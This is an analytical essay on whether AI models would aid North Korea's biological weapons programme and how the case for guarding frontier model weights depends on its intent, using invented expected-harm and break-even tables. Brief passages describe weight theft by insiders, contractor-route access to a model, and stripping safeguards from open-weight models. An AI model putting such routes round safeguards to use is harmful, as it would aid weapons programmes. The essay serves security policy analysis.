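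Brent's conversations are better evidence of what a trained scientist can get from a model than of what a beginner can, because Brent is an experienced molecular biologist who knew what to ask and could recognise a good answer. That could explain why most of the beginners in the trial by Hong and colleagues failed even with newer models. The conversations still would not prove that AI would help a state much, because a scientist who can recognise the right answer may not need much help to find it. The people with most to gain may be trained biologists working outside their own field, as in Anthropic's crop exercise.

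A better model is less likely to solve the organisational problems that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley raises. AI might pass some knowledge between units that are not allowed to meet, without the risk that a human go-between would defect. But the units would need permission to use it and share their results with it, and security officials might object to putting so many secrets in one place. North Korea appears to be cautious about who uses AI. Park Min-ju, a researcher in South Korea, thinks it highly likely that North Korean hackers and elite IT staff use ChatGPT only under surveillance, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North using generative AI to train hackers, conduct research, experts say* (2025).

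In *Revolution or Evolution?* (2025), Bajema and Zarka take a position between the two sides. They spent a year surveying and interviewing weapons specialists, with funding from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The specialists expected states with skilled staff and good resources to gain the most from AI. They also expected practical problems, because AI experts and biologists rarely work in the same teams and good data on the later stages of weapons development are scarce.

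Bajema and Zarka mainly complain that writing about AI and biological weapons neglects intent, which they call the "linchpin". They want analysts to ask what problem AI would solve for a particular government and whether older methods already solve it well enough. The specialists widely believed that AI doesn't fundamentally change most actors' decisions about developing and using biological weapons. Many added that governments usually stick with methods they know.

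This expert opinion predates Mythos 5 and probably overstates how fixed intent is. How much a government wants a weapon depends partly on what it costs. If AI made an improvement much cheaper, a leader with only a mild interest might approve one he would once have rejected. But he would also compare it with the other things AI could improve.

### How each motive would shift

A more reliable weapon would strengthen the insurance motive more than any other. In the earlier example of a nuclear arsenal with a biological backup, a 30% reliable backup was worth about 18 extra warheads. If AI raised its reliability to 60%, the backup would be worth about 45 warheads, or two to five years of production at the rates outsiders have estimated.

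AI may be unable to make a biological weapon reliable. Models learn from data, and nobody has good data on the effects of such a weapon because, as Koblentz argued, no state can test one realistically. Anthropic could not check whether the biological designs that Mythos 5 produced would work. Its chemistry testers also noticed that the model presented made-up figures as confidently as those it had found in a source. AI might therefore increase Kim's confidence in a weapon faster than it increased the weapon's reliability. That would not deter his enemies, but it could make him more willing to use the weapon.

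Greater reliability would not solve the problem of secrecy either, with one partial exception. If North Korea's enemies learned that it had stolen a powerful AI model, they might assume that its biological weapons had improved, but they would also have warning to prepare.

In a war, better advice from a model would not remove the delay between infection and illness, and AI is already improving weapons without this delay. According to Kim Sang-bae, North Korea reportedly uses older server chips, consumer graphics cards and mobile processors to analyse reconnaissance images, track targets and control unmanned systems. If AI improves these weapons faster than biological ones, it could reduce the military's demand for biological weapons. Advice from a model would help even less with coercion, because it cannot make others more likely to believe a government's promise to stop.

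North Korea does not need AI to kill an exile, since an old nerve agent was enough in 2017. Bajema and Zarka think states' interest in biological weapons has moved from the battlefield towards covert, targeted or deniable operations. Such operations fit North Korea's record better than mass killing does, but any new method would have to be better than those that already work. Kim would probably find AI more useful for surveillance of opponents at home than for weapons against them.

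AI could increase North Korea's fear of American germ warfare. Infobae reports that OpenAI gives government bodies separate access to GPT-Rosalind-6 for approved biosecurity, health and biodefence work. An official in Pyongyang who already believes in a secret American programme could easily see this access as part of that programme and ask for something similar.

If habit keeps the North Korean programme going, AI could improve it without any decision by Kim. If another part of the government already had a powerful model, letting a laboratory use it would cost little. However, selling know-how might become less profitable, because customers could get more of it directly from AI models.

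### Whether AI strengthens the restraints

Defenders will have AI too. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. One of its aims is to discover medicines and vaccines faster. The start-up Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens, according to Homeland Security News Wire.

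The United States and South Korea will probably gain more from AI overall than North Korea, because they have far more computing power, scientists and hospitals and can test their defences in the open. But an attacker can choose when to strike, and designing a vaccine faster achieves little if trials, manufacturing or public reluctance delay its use. The American smallpox vaccination campaign fell short even though the vaccine already existed.

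Some safeguards also work better against individuals than against states. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra argues for a strategy with several layers, which Hindustan Times lists as restricting access, screening precursors, detecting misuse, and deterrence and response. A state with its own laboratories and a stolen model would depend less on a company's model and commercial suppliers than a beginner might, so deterrence and response would matter more.

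AI could make a biological attack harder or easier to trace to its source. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American group, warns that AI could produce agents that existing attribution methods miss, but says it can also help those methods keep up. AI would have less effect on the other ways of identifying an attacker, such as defectors, intercepted messages and a short list of suspects.

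The invented mass attack that illustrated the threat of punishment gave North Korea 10 units of benefit for an expected cost of 24. Suppose AI changed those numbers:

| Change | Benefit | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 24 |
| Chance of identification halves | 10 | 12 |
| Benefit doubles | 20 | 24 |
| Both | 20 | 12 |
| Both, but better defences then halve the benefit | 10 | 12 |

In this example, the attack becomes worthwhile only if AI makes it both more effective and harder to trace, and better defences can reverse that result. The real numbers are unknown, and Kim might misjudge them. But the penalty is so large that a modest improvement in the weapon would not make a mass attack attractive to a leader who expects to survive.

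AI would probably change the risk of blowback least, because that risk depends on the type of agent and on North Korea's own hospitals. A model's forecast of how a disease would spread might reassure Kim, but he would be relying on an untested prediction for his own survival.

### What North Korea is known to do with AI

Public reporting shows North Korea using AI mainly for theft, espionage and weapons it is willing to display. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* describes IT workers who use language models to write their CVs and to answer job interview questions from live subtitles. One worker interviewed with an AI company and, on the same day, drew interest from about 20 other firms, all for jobs in AI development. Some of these workers have permission to steal their employers' technology, which can support North Korea's AI projects.

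The same article describes hackers using AI to write phishing emails and malicious code, and predicts that the government will use it more for domestic surveillance. It also says North Korea often favours the "path of least resistance" over original development, for instance by adapting open-source software. This is close to what Bajema and Zarka's specialists expected of weapons programmes.

In August 2026 the South Korean security firm Genians reported signs that Kimsuky, a hacking group linked to the North Korean government, was running language models on its own machines. Aaj News' *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says* (2026) said this would let the group analyse documents without sending them to an outside company, but noted that the findings had no independent confirmation. Genians said the group was still attacking foreign diplomatic missions and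 military, security and cryptocurrency targets. The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, July 7, 2026* (2026) suggested that North Korea might be acquiring advanced graphics cards illicitly, and also linked the cards to cybercrime.

The closest thing to a scientific use is Fountain of Wisdom, a chatbot that North Korea showed at an exhibition in Pyongyang in October 2026. An AI institute at Kim Il Sung University developed it with a company that sells smartphones. Tom's Hardware's *North Korea shows off new 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* reports that it is only for questions about science and technology, and carries a warning to users that they alone are responsible for any malicious use. New Atlas' *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom* says the developers probably built it on an existing open-weight model, and quotes 38 North's view that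 a lack of large data centres could hold back the most advanced models. A tool like this could possibly help any scientist, including one in a weapons laboratory.

None of these reports describes North Korea using AI for biological weapons. This is only weak evidence that no such work exists, because the reports come mostly from people who track hackers or study what North Korea chooses to display. Both groups would probably miss a biologist using a model on a closed network. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that such work exists, and a 10% chance that the public would hear about it if it did. Hearing nothing should lower the first estimate only to about 28%.

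Competition for computing power is better evidence that biology is not the first priority. North Korea is short of advanced chips, and the known demand for them comes from hackers, who bring in money, and from weapons that Kim has publicly ordered. But running a model for a few scientists takes far less computing power than training one, so a biological programme might get what it needed even if it were a low priority.

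## How far the case for guarding model weights depends on North Korean intent

AI developers would want to keep the weights of their best models secret even if North Korea had never worked on biological weapons. The models are worth a great deal of money, and American politicians worry more about theft by China than by North Korea. North Korea's biological aims therefore affect the case for security only where those reasons don't already justify it.

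### Who makes the theft argument

The best-known study of how to protect model weights is by RAND (2024), which interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Companies have always had a commercial reason to protect weights. RAND adds that future models may pose risks of "national security significance", and gives biotechnology and cybersecurity as examples of areas where people could misuse them. RAND expects some of the thieves to be states, and mentions North Korea as a country that spends heavily on cyber operations, allegedly $400 million to $800 million a year.

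Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, went further in an interview that year. He listed "rogue states" among those who would use AI for harm, and said biology was one of his most acute concerns (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*). The phrase "rogue states" usually includes North Korea, but it is not evidence of what any particular state wants.

Developers have mostly worried about thieves other than North Korea. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* justified tighter security for Claude Opus 4 by the danger that someone would misuse it for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But the measures were meant to stop "sophisticated non-state attackers". A footnote, which AI for Less Suffering reproduces, put threats from nation states out of scope unless they used familiar methods. Anthropic's policy at the time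 tied this level of security to its threshold for helping people with basic technical training, which concerns terrorists more than governments. By June 2026, when it assessed Mythos 5, the company was also considering theft by sophisticated states.

Washington usually suspects China of AI theft. Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) was for a hearing titled "Stealth Stealing: China's Ongoing Theft of U.S. Innovation". The Washington Times (2026) reported that Senator Tom Cotton and ten Republican colleagues warned in January 2026 that Chinese nationals at Energy Department laboratories increased the risk of theft from the American AI programme. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* notes that biology is critical for weapons development, but it discusses only China's motives for theft.

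Recorded Future, a company that sells information about security threats, published *Lazarus Doesn't Need AGI* in April 2026. The article calls North Korea the actor with the strongest motive to get access to frontier AI, and criticizes the policy debate for being "locked on US versus China". The motive it describes is money, and it does not mention biology.

People who worry about biological weapons mostly discuss terrorists or unnamed states, while the article that singles out North Korea focuses on cryptocurrency theft. The argument about North Korea's biological weapons combines these two concerns. There is good evidence that North Korea steals technology and some evidence that AI could help a biological weapons programme, but neither shows that North Korea would steal a model for that purpose.

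### The expected harm as a product

The five premises of the theft argument can be turned into a rough formula for the expected harm:

expected harm = T × B × S × U × D

- **T** is the chance that North Korea steals the weights of a frontier model.
- **B** is the chance that it then puts the model to biological work.
- **S** is how much the model raises the chance that this work produces a usable weapon.
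- **U** is the chance that North Korea then uses the weapon.
- **D** is the harm if it does.

In this formula, B depends on North Korea's intent to develop biological weapons, and U depends on its intent to use them. Because the factors multiply, halving either one halves the expected harm, and halving both reduces it to a quarter.

Suppose two analysts agree about everything except North Korea's motives:

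| | Sceptical analyst | Worried analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft (T) | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of biological work (B) | 10% | 50% |
| Added chance of success (S) | 10 points | 10 points |
| Chance of use (U) | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths if used (D) | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected deaths | 6 | 150 |

These numbers are invented. But they show how two fivefold disagreements about motive become a 25-fold disagreement about the danger.

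This formula can give too low a figure if B and U are estimated separately, because a leadership that wants biological weapons enough to put a stolen model to work on them is also more likely than average to use them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the leadership is eager, in which case B is 80% and U is 20%. Otherwise it is indifferent, and B is 5% and U is 1%. Averaged separately, B is 12.5% and U is 2.9%, which multiply to about 0.4%. Multiplying B by U in each case before averaging gives the correct figure of about 1.6%, more than four times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the leadership is eager. So even if North Korea is probably indifferent, the result depends heavily on the exact chance that it is eager.

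The formula also leaves out accidents, so the danger would not fall to zero even if U did.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks doubt about motive is the best objection to his warnings about AI and biology. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he replies that even an extremely rare motive "only has to materialize once". He is writing about disturbed individuals and terrorists, and the reply works much better for them than for states. If each of a million people has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. North Korea has only one government, though it can reconsider every year. A 1% annual chance of an attempt adds up to 18% over 20 years, but assuming even that 1% is already a substantial claim about what its leaders want.

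### Reasons to steal a model that have nothing to do with biology

North Korea might steal a model for one purpose and later use it for another. The chance of theft therefore depends on everything a model could do for the government, most obviously bring in money.

The FBI blames North Korean hackers for the recent theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Straits Times' *North Korea's hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* reports that the haul was worth nearly 20% of the country's estimated annual economic output, and that exchanges and investigators have since frozen about $2.8 billion of it. Experts told the newspaper that the hackers seem to be using AI extensively. Recorded Future thinks North Korea needs only a 20% to 30% productivity gain from AI in its existing operations. On the roughly $2 billion it stole in 2025, that would be worth $400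 million to $600 million a year.

Hackers don't need the weights to get this benefit, though. According to the American news site KSL.com (2026), North Korean hackers can run open-weight models, and a South Korean security firm says one group has built its own language-model tools. They can also use a company's model through somebody else's account, as in Recorded Future's example. In April 2026 unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Claude Mythos through a contractor without copying the weights, so guarding the weights more closely would not have stopped them.

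A biological laboratory has more reason than a hacker to want its own copy of a model. Developers watch especially closely for biological misuse and can close an account when they find it, as Anthropic did with the scientists it blocked in 2026. A secret programme would also be reluctant to send its questions to an American company's servers. North Korea's biologists, if they are interested at all, may therefore gain more from stolen weights than its hackers would, even though the hackers have the stronger motive to get access to AI.

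The other motives look weaker for North Korea. It could not make much money by offering a stolen model to the public, because it lacks the chips to serve many customers and sanctions would keep most of them away. It could sell a copy to another government, and the risk would then also depend on that government's intentions. But a buyer would pay much less if open-weight models were only slightly worse. A government with enough computing power might use a stolen model, especially an unreleased one, to speed up its own AI research, but North Korea is short of computing power.

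Weights are attractive to a poor country because stealing them saves it the cost of training. RAND put that cost at $78 million for GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, while running the model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The newest models cost far more to train, so stealing their weights saves more.

North Korean hackers have already reached parts of the AI industry. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71*, Google attributed one of the largest attacks in a recent wave against the industry's software to hackers with links to North Korea. That doesn't mean they came near any weights. But even a careful company could lose its weights to an insider. Nevo imagines 50 employees who can read the weights, each with a 2% chance of stealing them. If they decide independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

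North Korea could also become interested in using a model for biological weapons after stealing it. Kim might change his mind, or a successor might have different plans. If the chance that the leadership starts using a stolen model for this work is 3% each year, the chance over ten years is 26%. The possibility of a later change is the best reply to the argument that North Korea does not want better biological weapons today, but it assumes that the stolen model will still be useful years later.

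### When a security measure pays for itself

A simple example shows how much a security decision depends on these motives. Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and lowers the chance of theft by 20 percentage points. A theft does 3 units of harm whatever North Korea's biological aims are, for instance through more successful hacking. It does 20 more if North Korea is certain to pursue better biological weapons with the model. That figure already allows for the chance that the work fails or that North Korea never uses the result.

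If *p* is the chance that North Korea would pursue biological weapons, the measure prevents 0.2 × (3 + 20*p*) units of harm on average. It is worthwhile when this is more than 1, which happens when *p* is above 10%.

The answer changes quickly with the size of the other harms:

| Other harm from a theft | Chance of biological pursuit at which the measure breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 1 | 20% |
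| 3 | 10% |
| 4 | 5% |
| 5 or more | 0% |

If the other harms amount to 5 units or more, the measure is justified even if North Korea has no interest in biological weapons. Anyone who thinks that hacking and the loss of trade secrets are already that serious can support it without knowing what North Korea intends.

How much North Korea's intent matters also depends on the cost of the measure. With other harms of 3, the measure prevents 0.6 units of harm if North Korea is certain not to pursue biological weapons with the model, and 4.6 if it is certain to. If the measure costs less than 0.6, it is worth taking whatever North Korea intends. If it costs more than 4.6, preventing these harms is never enough to justify it. The dispute about motive matters only when the cost is between those two figures.

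RAND's most urgent recommendations, which include keeping fewer copies of the weights and letting fewer people read them, are probably among the cheaper ones. RAND thought companies could carry out most of these within about a year. Completely isolated networks and specialised hardware are among the most expensive measures. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take around five years. That effort would be hard to justify against North Korea alone, because its hackers, though very good, have fewer resources than China's.

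A measure that stops Chinese spies from copying the weights will often stop North Korean ones too. The main exception is that North Korea is unusually active in getting its own people hired under false names, so developers have a particular reason to verify the identities of remote employees and contractors. North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts are enough to justify that check, whether or not it wants AI help with biological weapons.

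### What a theft adds to open-weight models

North Korea can download an open-weight model today, so a theft should be judged only by what the stolen model does better than open-weight ones. RAND likewise says on security that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public, and that a developer should consider whether others already offer comparable capabilities.

Nor does a thief gain much freedom from safeguards by stealing a closed model, since people can remove them from open ones. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. What remains is the difference in ability, and the published estimates of that are mostly about other subjects:

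- In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated that open-weight models had lagged behind the best closed ones by about three months on average. It used an index that combines many general tests.
- In September 2026 the leading open-weight models scored around 45 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, while the best closed model scored 58. This index also covers general ability, and the gap in points doesn't translate directly into months.
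- The Chinese company Moonshot says that its open-weight Kimi K3 still trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some closed models at certain tasks. One of these is rebuilding software projects from scratch.

None of these figures covers biology, where the gap could be smaller because much of the knowledge is in published papers that any developer can use. It could also be larger, because closed developers are building specialised biology models and the makers of open models may leave dangerous material out of the training data. Lawfare asked how soon another developer would match Claude Opus 4's abilities in biology, and noted that one might already have done so without announcing it. A matching model would help North Korea only if its developer released the weights or failed to protect them.

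If open-weight models could already give North Korea half of the biological benefit in the break-even example, a theft would add 10 units of biological harm instead of 20. The measure would then be worthwhile only if the chance that North Korea pursues biological weapons is above 20%. If open models also provide half of what hackers would gain from a stolen model, the other harms fall from 3 units to 1.5 and the threshold rises to 35%.

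This also weakens the argument about future leaders. As Nevo points out, a model able to do something terrible stays dangerous after its developer has moved on to a better one, but the theft stops adding to the danger once an equally capable open-weight model is available. If that takes a year, only a change of mind within that year matters. At 3% a year, the chance of that is 3%, compared with 26% over a decade. A theft would have lasting effects only if open models stopped catching up in biology, for example because governments restricted them or developers learned to keep dangerous abilities out of them.

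Governments have not agreed on whether to prohibit open weights. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia but not Anthropic, urged policymakers not to, arguing in part that defenders need capable models too. For anyone worried mainly about North Korea's biologists, this dispute matters at least as much as theft, because downloading a model is much easier than stealing one.

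### Planning by capability or by intent

In 1958 the American political scientist J. David Singer proposed that the threat a government perceives equals estimated capability multiplied by estimated intent. If either factor is zero, so is the perceived threat, which is why the United States doesn't worry about British nuclear weapons. The formula for theft is a longer version of Singer's formula.

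Military planners often argue that they should prepare for what an enemy could do and ignore what it seems to want. A leader can change his mind in a day or lie about his intentions, whereas a new defence takes years to build. This argument is stronger than usual for model weights, because nobody can take back a stolen copy. If the best protections take five years to develop, a company that waits for clear evidence of Kim's intentions will start too late.

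Planners who ignore intent have no good way to choose whom to prepare for. In 2016 South Korea's defence ministry said that North Korea could produce various biological agents on its own, but John Parachini of RAND comments in *North Korea's CBW Program* (2018) that "the same could be said for many other countries" with similar industry. He distinguishes North Korea by its aggressive behaviour and its record of breaking agreements, both of which people use to judge its intent.

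American estimates of the programme have also changed too often for a company to tie its security budget to them. According to Parachini, the CIA said in 1997 that North Korea could support a limited biological weapons effort. In 2005 its director said the programme was active and that North Korea possibly had weapons ready for use. In 2014 the intelligence agencies stopped listing North Korea among suspected biological programmes in their public assessments, but they have since begun mentioning it again. A company that followed these statements would have raised its budget, cut it and raised it again, while the programme itself might have hardly changed.

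The worst-case planner is therefore right that developers should not wait for proof of intent, but wrong to ignore intent altogether. A rough probability is enough for most security decisions. In the original break-even example, someone who puts the chance of North Korea pursuing biological weapons between 15% and 60% doesn't need to narrow it down, because the measure is worthwhile anywhere in that range.

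### Iraq and the cost of inferring too much

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies knew a good deal about the country's past weapons programmes but little about their current state. They took Saddam Hussein's evasiveness as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Parachini argues that Saddam had given the programmes up but feared looking weak to Iran, the United States and his own people. Much of the evidence about biological weapons came from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who claimed to have worked on mobile laboratories. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the UN Security Council in February 2003, and in 2011 the defector admitted that he had made it up.

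The conclusion that North Korea would steal an AI model to make better biological weapons needs its own evidence. Inferring it only from the country's past biological programme, secrecy and theft of advanced technology would be the same mistake, even though each of those points is plausible. Parachini says that many defectors' reports about the biological programme are second-hand, repeat press stories or are evidently wrong.

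How much harm a false alarm does depends on how people respond to it. The mistake about Iraq helped start a war that killed well over 100,000 people, while a company that overestimates North Korea's interest in biological weapons spends too much on security and slows its own researchers. A 10% chance that North Korea is pursuing these weapons may therefore be enough to justify stronger security for model weights, but it would be a terrible reason to bomb a laboratory in a nuclear-armed country. Parachini similarly favours hedging against unlikely threats when the consequences would be severe, but warns that fear of North Korea's weapons could lead to a mistaken pre-emptive attack.

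Exaggerated warnings can also create the interest they warn about. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that he and his associates had noticed biological weapons only because their enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. North Korea has known about these weapons for at least 60 years, but if American officials and AI companies keep saying that AI will transform them, someone in Pyongyang may decide to reconsider a neglected programme.
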